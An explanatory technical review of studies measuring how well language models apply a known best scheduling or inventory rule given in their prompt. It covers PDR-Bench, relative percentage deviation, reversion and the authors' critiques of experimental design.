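# Implicit planning in language models: how well they use a known best strategy when it is given to them

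## What it means to give a model the best strategy, and how its use is measured

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Programmers increasingly use these models to make sequences of decisions, such as which job a factory should run next or how much stock a warehouse should order this week. For many of these tasks, somebody already knows a good rule, so the obvious approach is to write it into the prompt, the text the model receives, and let the model apply it.

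A model with a rule in its prompt may score lower than a few lines of code that apply the same rule correctly every time, even if the model can explain the rule without a mistake. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "knowing-doing gap" for cases where a model correctly describes how to solve a problem, sometimes even giving the correct algorithm, and then fails to carry it out. The remedy it mentions is to run the model's algorithm in an ordinary interpreter, which would not help if the algorithm were wrong. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied a simple case in which Google's Gemma 2 models had to choose repeatedly between buttons with unknown payouts. The models often reasoned correctly about the choice and then pressed a different button.

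### Jobs, machines and rules

Many of the experiments use scheduling problems. A *job* is a piece of work, usually a series of *operations* in a fixed order. A *machine* handles one operation at a time. The *makespan* is the time at which the last job finishes, and the usual aim is to minimize it. *ReflecSched* (Cao and Yuan, 2025) gives language models a version in which some operations can run on any of several machines, so the scheduler must pick both an operation and a machine for it. In this version, new jobs also arrive and machines break down during the work. A *priority dispatching rule* makes each pick by one criterion. For example, "shortest processing time" picks the operation that takes the least time.

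An *instance* is one concrete problem with all its numbers filled in. A *strategy*, or policy, specifies which action the scheduler should take in every situation that can come up. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues, 2025) defines a plan as a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. If a machine breaks down halfway, such a plan may be useless, but a strategy still specifies what to do next. A *heuristic* is a simple strategy that takes little computation to apply and is often good but not guaranteed to be optimal.

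The best available rule can differ from the optimal strategy. For example, two identical machines must run five jobs of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 hours. The longest-first rule takes the longest remaining job and puts it on the machine with less work so far. One machine ends up with 8, 5 and 4 and the other with 7 and 6, so the last job finishes after 17 hours. Shortest-first takes 18 hours, so longest-first is the best rule if an experimenter tries only those two. But putting 8 and 7 on one machine and the rest on the other takes only 15 hours, which is the minimum possible because the jobs add up to 30 hours and there are two machines.

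Job-shop scheduling is NP-hard, so no known method finds the optimum quickly on every large instance, and experimenters often settle for the best strategy in a fixed set. In PDR-Bench, Cao and Yuan's set of test problems, the "optimal heuristic" for each instance is whichever of 24 rule combinations gave the shortest makespan. A better name is the *known best rule*, meaning the strategy that an experimenter has shown, by proof or by running the alternatives, to work best on a given problem.

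A strategy can be best for one instance or best overall across a collection. In *Automated Algorithm Selection*, Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues (2018) call the algorithm with the best overall performance the single best solver. They compare it with the virtual best solver, a hypothetical selector that picks the best algorithm for each instance. The two usually differ, because on practically all hard problems different algorithms win on different instances. A model that ignores a rule recommended in the prompt may therefore be acting sensibly if the rule is good on average but bad for the instance at hand.

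### Finding, choosing and executing

A model may schedule badly because it can't *find* a good strategy, because it knows several and *chooses* the wrong one, or because it has the right one but fails to *execute* it. Putting the known best rule in the prompt is an attempt to remove the first two causes.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated execution almost completely. They gave models a dictionary that pairs common words with numbers. At each turn they named one or more words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. The named words provide the plan and the dictionary provides the knowledge, so the model only has to carry out the steps.

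Measuring how well a model chooses a strategy needs a different design. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) let a model declare one of four ways of planning each task, and separately ran all four on every task. They could then compare the results of the model's own choices with those of the best single way used throughout and those of the best choice for each task. Success rates alone don't distinguish an execution problem, where an agent declares a good plan and then drifts from it, from a choosing problem, where it faithfully follows an unsuitable plan.

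Planning may involve more than one ability. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted statistical models to language models' answers to eight kinds of planning question, and found that two abilities explained the pattern of answers better than one. The first is judging whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The second is working out which situations can be reached and what every solution has to pass through. A model that is given a dispatching rule can probably skip most of the second kind of work, but it still has to do the first.

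### Two meanings of "implicit planning"

In one sense of implicit planning, an agent picks actions that serve a later goal without using an external search program to lay out and compare possible futures. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) examined whether an agent could count as planning without an explicit model or simulation of its surroundings. Its agent solved considerably more Sokoban puzzles, in which the player pushes boxes into place, when it had extra time to compute before its first move, as one would expect of a planner. Aghzal and colleagues apply the idea to language models, writing that a model must "implicitly simulate" the positions that follow in order to give directions through a maze. Oota and colleagues likewise describe an agent as planning implicitly when it acts one step at a time with no declared plan.

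Interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a network, uses the term "implicit planning" more narrowly. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call planning implicit if the goal is represented in the network's hidden activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, and explicit if the goal is represented in the output itself. They also require the representation to influence the output that leads up to the goal. For example, when a model writes a rhyming couplet, it should encode something about the coming rhyme early on, and that encoding should influence the words before the rhyme.

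A model that writes out its reasoning before it chooses is planning implicitly in the first sense, because no search program helps it, but explicitly in the second. The first sense applies to experiments with scheduling, puzzles, bandits (repeated choices between options with unknown payouts), step-by-step procedures and conflicting instructions, because they all measure behaviour. The second sense applies to latent planning experiments, which test what a network can plan without written reasoning.

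### The gap and the four-way comparison

The *strategy-use gap* puts a number on the opening puzzle:

strategy-use gap = score of the strategy run by a program − score of the model given the same strategy

For makespan, where lower is better, the two terms change places. Scheduling researchers usually report the difference as a percentage, the *relative percentage deviation*:

RPD = 100 × (model's makespan − reference makespan) / reference makespan

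If longest-first finishes in 17 hours and the model takes 18, the RPD against the rule is about 5.9%. If the model happens to find the 15-hour schedule, the RPD is about −11.8%. A negative gap is possible whenever the known best rule is not optimal. The average gap can therefore be near zero even when the model often departs from the rule, because some departures happen to produce shorter schedules.

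The program and the model must also work from the same information. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) makes this point about stock-ordering tasks with hidden causes, such as a supplier in trouble. If only the reference policy can see those causes, the model's shortfall mixes the effects of missing information with those of failing to act on information it had. In *STOCKTAKE*, the reference policy reads the same weekly observations as the model, and both face the same sequence of shocks. The paper discloses that the reference policy still has an advantage, because it knows the true probabilities behind the shocks while the model gets only a description in words. Deb and Krishnan also give the model no strategy, so their score measures a wider shortfall than the strategy-use gap.

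A single gap does not show whether the rule helped, so an experiment needs four conditions on the same instances. *Guiding Large Language Models with Genetic Programming-Evolved Heuristic Knowledge* (Tian, Mei and Zhang, 2026) ran all four on project scheduling. Its rules came from genetic programming, which creates new formulas from existing ones and keeps those that work.

| Condition | What the model receives | Name used by Tian and colleagues |
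|---|---|---|
| Model without the rule | The problem only | Basic |
| Model offered the rule | The problem, and the rule as advice | Rule Reference |
| Model ordered to use the rule | The problem, and the rule as an instruction | Rule Follow |
| Rule alone | No model; a program applies the rule | GP Rule |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is the room for improvement. If it is small, the experiment reveals little about strategy use, because the model does about as well without help. The strategy-use gap is the difference between the last two rows. This gap is harder to interpret in studies that offer the rule without requiring the model to follow it. Tian and colleagues' advisory prompt, for example, allows the model to depart from the rule when other information gives stronger evidence, so doing so is not a failure to follow instructions.

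The condition without the rule also helps detect *reversion*, in which a model acts as it would have without the instruction, although the prompt told it to use another strategy. Detecting this requires putting the model in the same situation with and without the rule and checking whether its wrong actions with the rule match what it does without it. A poor score alone is not enough, because a model that makes random arithmetic errors also scores poorly.

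### Where the use of a rule can fail

Tian and colleagues print a small example of a rule at work. For each candidate activity, the scheduler multiplies the latest time by which it should finish by a measure of the resources it needs, and starts the candidate with the lowest product. Four candidates score 400, 300, 320 and 360, so the second one wins. A program does this in microseconds. A model has at least five chances to go wrong:

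1. **Understanding the rule.** The model may take the highest product instead of the lowest, or multiply the wrong columns.
2. **Reading the state.** Cao and Yuan describe a case in which the prompt listed how much work a job would have left *after* a proposed operation. The model read the zero as a sign that the operation was already complete, and ruled it out.
3. **Calculating.** It may get 15 × 20 wrong, or get all four products right and then misjudge which is smallest.
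4. **Keeping to the rule.** The model may find that the second candidate has the lowest product and start the third because it looks more urgent. It may also follow the rule for thirty decisions and then stop. Reversion belongs here.
5. **Writing a valid action.** Schmied and colleagues' program searched the model's text for an answer in a set format and, when it found no valid one, took a random action. The score then includes choices that the model never made.

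These problems need different fixes. Clearer wording may help with the first and a calculator with the third, but neither will help much when a model has the right answer but chooses another.

### Scoring the outcome and scoring each action

Most experiments score the outcome, meaning the makespan, the reward or the share of tasks solved. The alternative is to check each action against the one the rule prescribes. The five-job example shows that these measures can disagree. Suppose a model follows longest-first except at the second step, where it puts the 7-hour job on the same machine as the 8-hour job. It finishes in 15 hours, two fewer than the rule takes. If it instead departs from the rule only at the fourth step, by putting the 5-hour job on the busier machine, it finishes in 18 hours. Both runs match the rule on four of five actions, so checking actions gives them the same score even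 though their outcomes differ by three hours.

So an outcome score cannot show where a failure occurred, or even whether one did, because five different faults can produce the same makespan. It does measure how much the deviations worsen the result, which is what matters in a factory.

In other tasks one mistake makes the whole run fail, so the outcome exaggerates how often the model goes wrong. Sinha and colleagues separate *step accuracy*, the share of individual steps done correctly regardless of what happened before, from *task accuracy*, the share of runs with no mistake up to a given point. If a model gets each step right with probability p, mistakes are independent and it never corrects itself, its chance of a perfect run of t steps is p^t. At 99% per step that chance falls to one half after about 69 steps, and at 99.9% after about 693. Sinha and colleagues found that real models do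 not keep a constant error rate, but the calculation explains how a model can apply a rule correctly almost every time and still fail most long tasks.

Checking a model's actions one by one means comparing each with what the rule would do in the model's current situation, because after one departure the model is in a situation that the rule alone would never have reached. If the rule ranks two actions equally, either one counts as following it. Agreement proves little where only one action is available or where the model would have chosen the same action without the rule, so the useful evidence comes from decisions where the model would otherwise have chosen differently.

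Even then, a list of wrong actions shows when the model departed from the rule but not why. To investigate the cause, one can read the model's written reasoning, though it may not reflect the computation that produced the action, or one can look inside the network. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked inside a model moving through a small grid and estimated separately where it represented itself to be and which positions it preferred. They could then measure how much worse its move was than the best move given those estimates. A large difference suggests that the model failed in going from belief to action rather than in reading the state. Okcu and colleagues say that their measurements do not by themselves identify the cause of each failure.

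## Scheduling problems selected so that one rule is known to win

PDR-Bench is a set of scheduling problems for measuring the strategy-use gap. Cao and Yuan first posted it in August 2025, as part of the ReflecSched paper, and revised it in January 2026. For each problem, they know in advance which of 24 rules gives the shortest schedule. They put that rule in the prompt, have a language model schedule the jobs, and compare the model's makespan with the makespan from applying the rule alone.

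The model did worse than the rule, and Cao and Yuan concluded that it had gone back to the general habits it learned in training. The result is fairly convincing, but their explanation is much less so because the experiment measured only the finished schedules, not the decisions that led to them.

### Building the test set

A random generator draws the number of jobs, operations and machines, selects which machines can run each operation, and sets processing times that vary by up to 20% between machines. It then adds disturbances. Jobs arrive at different times during the first half of the simulated period, machines break down for 1 to 4 time units, some customers cancel, and every problem includes one emergency job.

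| | Normal scale | Small scale |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 15–20 | 3–5 |
| Operations per job | 2–4 | 2–4 |
| Machines | 3–5 | 3–5 |
| Machines that can run a given operation | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Processing time | 1–5 | 1–3 |
| Failure probability for each machine | 50% | 30% |
| Job cancellation probability | 30% | 20% |
| Instances generated | 200 | 200 |
| Instances kept for PDR-Bench | 111 | 12 |

Cao and Yuan simulated each instance under all 24 rules. Each rule pairs a way of choosing the operation, such as shortest processing time, with a way of choosing the machine, such as least idle time. The full list is probably the one that *DynaSchedBench* (Cao, Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives for a later benchmark, which combines eight ways of choosing an operation with three ways of choosing a machine.

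An instance went into PDR-Bench only if one pair beat all the others. If M(I, r) is the makespan of rule r on instance I, and r\* is the rule with the lowest makespan, the condition is

M(I, r′) > M(I, r\*) for every other rule r′

A tie for first place disqualifies an instance. At the small scale, 188 of the 200 instances failed this test. With only three to five jobs, there are few real choices, and many rules produce the same schedule or different schedules that finish at the same time. At the normal scale, a little over half the instances passed.

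The condition sets no minimum margin for the win. Processing times in these problems are not whole numbers, so different schedules often end at slightly different times, and a difference of 0.01 time units is enough. A typical normal instance has 17 jobs, three operations per job, an average of three time units per operation and four machines. It contains about 153 units of work, so the schedule takes at least 38 time units. If one rule finishes 0.1 units ahead of the runner-up, PDR-Bench treats it as the one right answer, even though the margin is about a quarter of one percent.

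### Three prompts and the result

Cao and Yuan gave the model the same problems under three conditions:

- **No rule.** The prompt describes the state of the factory and lists the possible actions.
- **All 24 rules.** The prompt also describes every rule, and the model may use them or not.
- **Only the best rule.** The prompt describes the one pair that won on this instance.

The prompt gives a name, an exact criterion and a short rationale for each rule. Under the shortest processing time rule, for example, the model should choose the candidate with the smallest value in the "min_pt" field, because quick tasks keep the machines busy.

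The condition with all 24 rules tests whether a model can predict how each rule will fare against arrivals and breakdowns that haven't happened yet. Cao and Yuan found the winner by running all 24 to the end, which the model can't do, so a poor result there is unsurprising. The condition with only the best rule tests execution, so it is the one that measures the strategy-use gap.

At each decision they sampled five answers from the model, at a temperature of 0.8 so that the answers would vary, and took the most common action. Voting removes many random slips. If each answer follows the rule 90% of the time and the five err independently, at least three are right about 99% of the time. But if each answer follows the rule only 40% of the time, at least three are right only 32% of the time, so voting makes a mistake more frequent when most answers share it.

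Some random error would remain even in the good case. With a 99.1% success rate per decision, about 35% of runs would still depart from the rule at least once over the 51 operations of the typical instance above.

Cao and Yuan report that the model given the best rule did not match that rule's makespan. They show the result in a chart of relative percentage deviations, with the best rule at 0%, but give no figures in the text, so the size of the gap is hard to state. The caption does not name a model. In an earlier version of the paper, they describe the chart as covering all the models in the study, which at that point were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. These models are now old, so the result is weak evidence of how large the gap would be for a leading model in late 2026.

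Still, unlike most studies, this design ensures that the rule is the best of the 24 on the exact instance the model has to solve, not just good on average. A model that copied the program's choices would score 0%, even if it knew nothing about scheduling. If the model scores worse than that, it took a different action at some point, and this made the schedule take longer.

### A two-machine example

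Suppose three jobs of length 2, 1 and 1 have to run on two identical machines, and each job goes to the machine with less work so far. The longest-first rule puts the 2 on one machine and both 1s on the other, for a makespan of 2. Shortest-first puts a 1 on each machine and then adds the 2 to one of them, for a makespan of 3. Longest-first is the unique winner, so this instance would pass the PDR-Bench test if these were the only two rules.

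If the prompt contains longest-first but the model uses shortest-first, its RPD is 100 × (3 − 2) / 2 = 50%. This large gap correctly indicates that the model ignored the rule.

But suppose the model breaks the rule by starting with a 1, then follows longest-first from then on. It puts the 2 on the empty machine and the other 1 on the same machine as the first 1. Both machines finish after 2 time units, so the RPD is 0% and the violation doesn't affect the makespan. Yet the model broke the rule on the only decision where following it requires choosing between jobs of different lengths. If it had placed the 2 first, the remaining jobs would have been identical.

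The example also exposes a slip in the paper. The January 2026 version prints the formula as

RPD = 100 × (model's makespan − best makespan) / model's makespan

which would turn the 50% into 33%. The usual formula divides by the best makespan. Cao and Yuan probably used the usual one in their calculations, because the printed version can never reach 100%, and their tables contain values as high as 147.97%. For small gaps the choice hardly matters (5% becomes 4.8%).

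### Did the model have to use the rule?

Cao and Yuan say that they explicitly instructed the model to use the best rule, but in the prompt excerpt in their appendix, they tell the model that it can choose to use the rules and that this is "NOT required" (capitals in the original).

The appendix's description of the rules as optional may apply only to the condition with all 24 rules. The excerpt lists one rule for operations and one for machines, so it could be either a shortened version of the full list or the complete text of a prompt with a single pair. The appendix prints no separate, mandatory wording for the best rule. It is unclear whether the model was under "Rule Follow" or "Rule Reference", the terms Tian and colleagues use for their scheduling prompts.

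If the rule was only a suggestion, a worse schedule points to poor judgment about when to take advice rather than an inability to follow instructions.

The rest of the prompt pulls against the rule as well. It casts the model as an expert scheduler who makes "smart, forward-looking decisions", which a dispatching rule does not do. After the rules come the list of possible actions and then the final instructions, which ask the model to balance four considerations:

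- **Urgency:** emergency jobs go before all others.
- **Constraints:** an operation that can run on only one machine may deserve priority.
- **Bottlenecks:** a machine that many future operations need should not be tied up with flexible work.
- **Flow:** a job with a lot of work left may need to start early, or it may be better to clear a quick one.

The prompt's advice about constraints and flow can easily contradict a dispatching rule. Suppose operation A takes 1.5 time units, can run on three machines and is the last step of its job. Operation B takes 2.5 units, can run on only one machine and is followed by 8 units of work. The shortest-processing-time rule selects A, but the advice about constraints and half of the advice about flow favor B. A model that picks B is arguably following the prompt, which asks it to weigh all the advice.

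A model could apply the rule at every decision and still not match the program's makespan. Some of the rules in the *DynaSchedBench* list rank jobs by how many operations they have left. Jobs in PDR-Bench have two to four operations, so these rules would often produce ties. Unless the prompt and the program break ties the same way, correctly applying one rule can produce different schedules. If the program that ran the 24 rules gave emergencies no special priority, a model that followed the prompt would also have to depart from the program whenever the rule ranked another job above the emergency job.

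The wording of a criterion may also matter. The machine rule in the excerpt selects the machine with the smallest "free until time", which seems to mean the time when the machine becomes free. Literally, though, the phrase means the time when it stops being free, and a model that read it that way would get the rule backwards.

### Picking the winner in hindsight

The best rule on a PDR-Bench instance is the one with the lowest of 24 results on one sequence of arrivals and breakdowns. Some of its advantage will come from suiting the problem and some from luck. For example, it may have left machine 2 idle just before the arrival of an urgent job that no scheduler could have foreseen.

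This makes almost any departure from the rule look bad. A model might ignore the recommendation and use a 25th strategy that is as good as the other 24 in general and no better or worse suited to this instance. By symmetry, that strategy has a 1 in 25 chance of producing the best schedule. Ignoring ties, an equally good scheduler would therefore lose to the known best rule on about 96% of instances.

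The size of the loss depends on how widely the rules differ. If the 24 makespans were independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3%, the lowest would typically be nearly 6% below the average, and a strategy of average quality would have an RPD of about 6%. The effect is probably smaller for real rules, which share parts and often make the same choices, but it would exist even if the model understood and calculated everything correctly.

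Some evidence suggests that the differences between rules are typically small. In *DynaSchedBench*, Cao and colleagues found that the best single rule averaged 1.11% above the best schedule for each instance and the median rule averaged 1.94%, although the worst rule was more than 50% above. These averages come from different problems and a different generator, so they don't give the winning margins in PDR-Bench. But if the margins are similar, many of the winning rules in PDR-Bench are barely ahead of the next few, and a model that used the second-best rule throughout would be marked as failing to use the right strategy even though its result was only a fraction of a percent worse.

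Choosing the problems in hindsight penalizes a model for departing from the rule, even when the departure was reasonable at the time. A model that follows the rule exactly gets the same lucky result as the rule, so there is no gap between them. The gap is therefore decent evidence that a model departed from the rule, but poor evidence that its choices were bad.

### The evidence for reversion

Cao and Yuan claim that the model not only departed from the rule but reverted to its general, pre-trained behaviour. To show this, they would need to compare the model's actions with and without the rule. They had the model schedule the same instances without a rule, but compared only makespans. Two runs can have the same makespan but share few actions, as the small three-job example shows. A model that misapplies the rule at random can also have the same average makespan as one that ignores it.

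The paper's other experiments offer some indirect support. One measures the *greedy decision ratio*, the share of decisions in which a model takes the option that looks best at that moment. The paper reports that this ratio was persistently high for every model tested without ReflecSched's guidance. In the paper's example of why this matters, the first operation of a job takes 1.34 time units on machine 3 and 1.90 on machine 2. Choosing machine 3 saves 0.56 units, but another job soon needs that machine, and the whole schedule finishes at 7.51 instead of 6.51.

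They measured greed on a separate set, GEN-Bench, with 20 normal and 18 small instances. They looked for instances on which the 24 rules give widely different makespans, while keeping the rules' average makespans over the whole set as close together as possible. Close averages matter because if one rule did much better than the rest overall, a model with a habit resembling that rule would look skilled.

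A high ratio in every model suggests a habit that models would revert to. But the models weren't told to use a different rule when the ratio was measured on GEN-Bench, so the result can't show that the habit persists when they are. The ratio also needs a baseline, because a model has to take the best-looking action when only one is available, and would take it half the time by chance when there are two. Most dispatching rules are also greedy. If greedy means choosing the quickest operation, a model that followed the shortest processing time rule perfectly would score 100%, and following it would be correct on a PDR-Bench instance where that rule wins.

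In another experiment, Cao and Yuan deleted the static data from the prompt. This data, the full description of the jobs and the machines' processing times, made up more than 70% of the text. The makespans barely changed, and the median ratio between runs with and without the data was close to 1. Cao and Yuan take this as strong evidence that the model largely ignores the data.

The median ratio near 1 could equally mean that the static block was of little use for the decision. The prompt separately lists every operation that is ready to run, with its processing time, its remaining work and the machines that can take it. A program that runs shortest processing time with least idle time needs only this list, so deleting the static block would leave its makespan ratio at exactly 1 on every instance, even though its decisions are grounded in the data. To tell whether a model neglects useful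 information, one would have to delete or alter something that a good scheduler needs. The median could also be near 1 if the deletion changed many actions but lengthened about as many schedules as it shortened.

The most detailed evidence comes from the logs of Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model smaller than any in the main comparison. Cao and Yuan describe three decisions from runs of their basic scheduler.

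In one case, a single operation was ready, and it would take 1.78 units on machine 1 or 2.66 on machine 3. All five answers were machine 1, with nearly identical reasoning that it was faster and no use of the other information in the prompt. This fits a greedy habit, and because all five answers agree, voting would not remove it. The choice may not have been a mistake, though, since nothing in the case study shows that machine 3 would have led to a shorter schedule.

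In another decision, the model misread the work that would remain after an operation as a sign that the operation was already complete. It therefore rejected a job's final operation, which took 2.99 units, and picked the first operation of another job, which took 1.85 units. The reasoning was wrong, but the shortest processing time rule would have picked the same operation, as would a rule that favours the job with the most work left. Checking actions alone would have counted this decision as a success under either rule.

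The decision about the emergency job comes closest to testing instruction-following. The prompt's rules required emergency jobs to come first, and job 6 was marked as one. Three of the five answers selected it. The other two were confused, and one wrongly stated that the list of possible actions contained no emergency job. The majority vote would still have produced the right action.

In the last failure, the model misread the list while trying to apply the priority and then gave up, which doesn't look like reversion. Misreading the remaining work was also an error about the state of the factory. Only the choice of the faster machine resembles a habit, and the model had no instruction to choose otherwise. If larger models fail in the same ways, part of the gap on PDR-Bench comes from reading errors rather than reversion.

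Cao and Yuan reject the idea that clearer labels would fix the problem with remaining work. They call the failure structural, a limit on the model's ability to distinguish the present from the future. That may be right for a model of this size, but the alternative is easy to test by renaming the field "work left after this operation", running the same decision again, and counting how many of the five answers are still wrong.

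### A more informative version

A better test would first check that the supposed best rule is in fact the best. Cao, Yuan and Liu (2026), in *Harmonizing Real-Time Constraints and Long-Horizon Reasoning*, use a suitable standard for another purpose. In their system, a language model writes new dispatching rules in the background while an existing rule runs the factory. The system switches to a new rule only if its improvement over repeated simulations meets a minimum percentage, effect size and t-statistic.

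The effect size d is the difference between the two average makespans divided by their pooled standard deviation. The t-statistic asks whether the difference could easily be chance. With n simulations of each rule the two are linked by

t = d × √(n/2)

An effect of 0.4 standard deviations gives t = 2 with 50 simulations, but with 5,000 an effect of only 0.04 is enough. Given enough simulations, a trivial advantage can therefore pass a statistical test, and the other two thresholds are there to exclude such cases.

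For PDR-Bench, this would mean simulating each factory many times with new arrivals and breakdowns, keeping it only if one rule wins clearly, and then testing the model on runs that weren't used in the selection. One drawback is that the rule would no longer be the best on every run, so the model could sometimes beat it by departing from it. But the model would be compared with a rule that was a good choice in advance, which is usually the kind of rule people write into a prompt.

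The prompt should also require the model to apply the rule at every decision, specify how to break ties and handle emergencies, and omit the advice about balancing other factors. Comparing results from this prompt with those from the existing one, which makes the rule optional, would show how much of the gap comes from the wording.

Giving the model a worse rule as a control would help test for reversion, even without looking at individual actions. In the three-job example, a model that follows instructions finishes after 2 time units when told to use longest-first and after 3 when told to use shortest-first. A model that always reverts to shortest-first finishes after 3 both times. If makespans don't change with the rule, the rule is having little effect, but if they change in step with it, the model is using the rule, however imperfectly, and the remaining gap has another cause.

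Individual decisions would give the most direct evidence of whether a model that departs from the rule is reverting to its own strategy or making mistakes. The experimenter would save each situation the model reaches, ask for a decision there with and without the rule, and keep the situations where the rule disagrees with the model's choice without it. Suppose there are 100 such situations, and the model follows the rule in 60 when given it. If 35 of the other 40 actions match what the model did without the rule, it is mostly reverting. If only 10 match and the other 30 are neither the rule's choice nor the model's usual one, it is mostly making mistakes.

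This count works only when at least three actions are available. If there are only two, and the rule and the habit favor different ones, every departure from the rule matches the habit, so a model that misreads a number would be indistinguishable from one that ignores its instructions.

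## Other comparisons between models and simple optimisation rules

PDR-Bench tested older models with a prompt that may not have required the rule, so its result needs support from other studies. Researchers have also compared language models with simple rules in project scheduling, stock ordering and textbook optimisation problems. Some gave the model the rule, so their results are direct evidence about the strategy-use gap. Others only compared the model's score with the rule's, which measures how good the model's own strategy is but not whether it can use one it is given.

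### Project scheduling with an evolved rule

Tian and colleagues instructed a model to follow a scheduling rule and also ran that rule as a program. Each project has 30 activities, some of which cannot start until others finish. The scheduler can choose among three ways to carry out each activity, which differ in duration and in the resources they need. It learns the exact duration only when the activity starts.

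Tian and colleagues used genetic programming to produce the rule, a scoring formula, from random combinations of quantities such as deadlines and resource needs. They judged each formula by the schedules it produced for a set of training projects. They ran this process 30 times for each type of project and saved the best formula from every generation. They then tested the saved formulas on new durations and picked a good one that was also short, because the model would have to calculate it for every candidate.

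The rule was chosen before the test durations were known, so it avoids the hindsight problem in PDR-Bench. But it is not guaranteed to be the best rule for any particular test.

Rule Follow instructs the model to use the formula, and Rule Reference offers the formula as advice. Two other kinds of guidance leave the formula out. Feature Selection removes every quantity from the prompt except those that appear most often in good formulas, while Feature Hint keeps every quantity but marks the frequent ones as important.

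DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its reasoning effort set to high, scheduled each project ten times with the same durations. The table shows the average normalised makespan over five projects of each type, where lower is better. Order strength measures how tightly the activities depend on one another. When it is high, the model has few activities to choose from at each step.

| Order strength | Rule as advice | Rule as an order | Rule run by a program |
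|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.47 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| 0.50 | 1.78 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
| 0.25 | 1.92 | 1.96 | 1.96 |

At an order strength of 0.75, the model told to follow the rule matched the program's makespan to two decimal places in all 50 runs. On one of these projects, the unguided model averaged 1.72, compared with 1.58 for both the rule and the model that followed it. So a model from 2026 can apply a formula correctly through a whole project, at least when it has few candidates to score.

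At 0.50, the model that had to follow the rule finished about 5% later than the program on average, and 14% later on the worst project. The instruction to follow the rule still helped a lot. On two of these projects, where the unguided model averaged 1.98 and 2.09, it closed 87% and 82% of the gap between the unguided model and the rule.

The model and the program had equal averages at 0.25, but the model must have departed from the rule. The program produces the same schedule every time when the durations are fixed, while the model's makespans varied between runs on all five projects. The averages were equal because the model did better than the program on two projects and worse on two, and the differences cancelled out.

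The rule also performed poorly on some of these looser projects. On one, it scored 2.00, worse than the unguided model's 1.93 and far worse than the 1.57 that the model reached with Feature Selection. Across the ten projects at 0.50 and 0.25, the order did significantly worse than the advice on three and significantly better on none.

Tian and colleagues suggest that the model misreads the rule or miscalculates when it has more candidates to score. This is plausible. The model can't be forgetting the instruction over a long run, because every decision starts from a fresh prompt. Tian and colleagues also show one decision that counts against the model reverting to its unguided choices. Without guidance, the model picked activity 19 because it was urgent and short, but when told to follow the rule, it picked activity 7, which had the lowest score. This is only one example, which they chose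 as an illustration.

Following the rule also takes many more tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The model uses most of them to reason through the formula for each candidate, and the total grows with the number of candidates. Rule Reference used the most tokens, perhaps because the model weighed the rule against everything else. Feature Selection used the fewest and still beat the unguided model on 11 of 15 projects, compared with 13 for Rule Follow.

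### Ordering stock with the rule's answer in the prompt

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had a program calculate how much stock to order and put the answer in the prompt. The program estimates demand from past sales, sets a target stock level and recommends ordering enough to reach it, up to a cap. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could then accept or change the recommendation. Accepting it only required copying a number, so difficulty with arithmetic can't explain a failure to follow it.

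When demand varied around a fixed average, as the rule assumes, the rule alone earned 0.802 of the ideal profit. The model earned 0.653 alone and 0.771 when given the rule's recommendations. It would have matched the rule by accepting every recommendation, so the shortfall came entirely from changing some of them. Baek and colleagues found that models sometimes mistake random variation for a real shift in demand.

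The prompt allowed these changes, explaining the rule's assumptions so that the model could override the rule when appropriate. This helped when the assumptions failed. In tests where delivery times were unpredictable and some deliveries never arrived, the rule scored 0.154, while the model with the recommendation scored 0.385. Over all 1,320 tests, the rule scored 0.445 and the model with the recommendation scored 0.538.

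*Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) uses a simpler problem with a provably optimal answer. A seller must order once, before knowing demand. If each sale earns $3, each unsold copy loses $1 and demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300, the seller should order 225 copies, enough to meet all demand 75% of the time. People tend to order too close to the average demand of 150. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4, GPT-4o and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model have similar biases, which persist even when the prompt includes the optimal formula.

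The biases may depend on the model and the prompt, so Liu and colleagues go too far when they attribute them to the models' architecture. GPT-4o ordered close to the optimum in the same study, and *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) reports that models order near the optimum even without the formula. The models that Liu and colleagues tested are also old.

### Matching the best dispatching rule without being told it

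DynaSchedBench, from the same research group as PDR-Bench, compares models with dispatching rules but does not tell the models to use one. Cao and colleagues built it because a random generator can make one factory trivial to schedule and the next nearly impossible. Their program generates a list of events, then moves job arrivals, rescales processing times, changes due dates and adjusts breakdowns until the factory matches chosen targets.

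They then score its difficulty from 0 to 100 by combining congestion, time pressure, complexity and disruption. The congestion part is

C = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + (a + p) / 2)

where ρ is the share of capacity in use at the busiest group of machines, and a and p measure how irregular the arrivals and processing times are. Raising ρ from 80% to 95% increases the first factor from 4 to 19, because a nearly full factory has little room to recover from a delay. The difficulty score has a correlation of 0.56 with the makespan difference between a random scheduler and the best fixed rule, so it captures some of what makes scheduling hard.

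#### More information and worse schedules

Cao and colleagues also varied how much information about the factory they included in the prompt. The basic prompt gave the state of the machines and the processing times. A fuller one added statistics such as queue lengths, and the fullest also described the factory's design, including which machines were likely to become bottlenecks. Schedules averaged 0.65% longer than the best schedule found for each instance when the prompt included the statistics, and 1.66% longer when it also included the design information. They call this the "Observability Paradox".

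The evidence for a general effect is weak. The medians were much closer, at 0.25% and 0.35%, and the standard error of the 1.66% figure was about one percentage point. If the average covers all 70 test instances, a single schedule about 70% longer than the best would account for almost all of the difference and for the large standard error.

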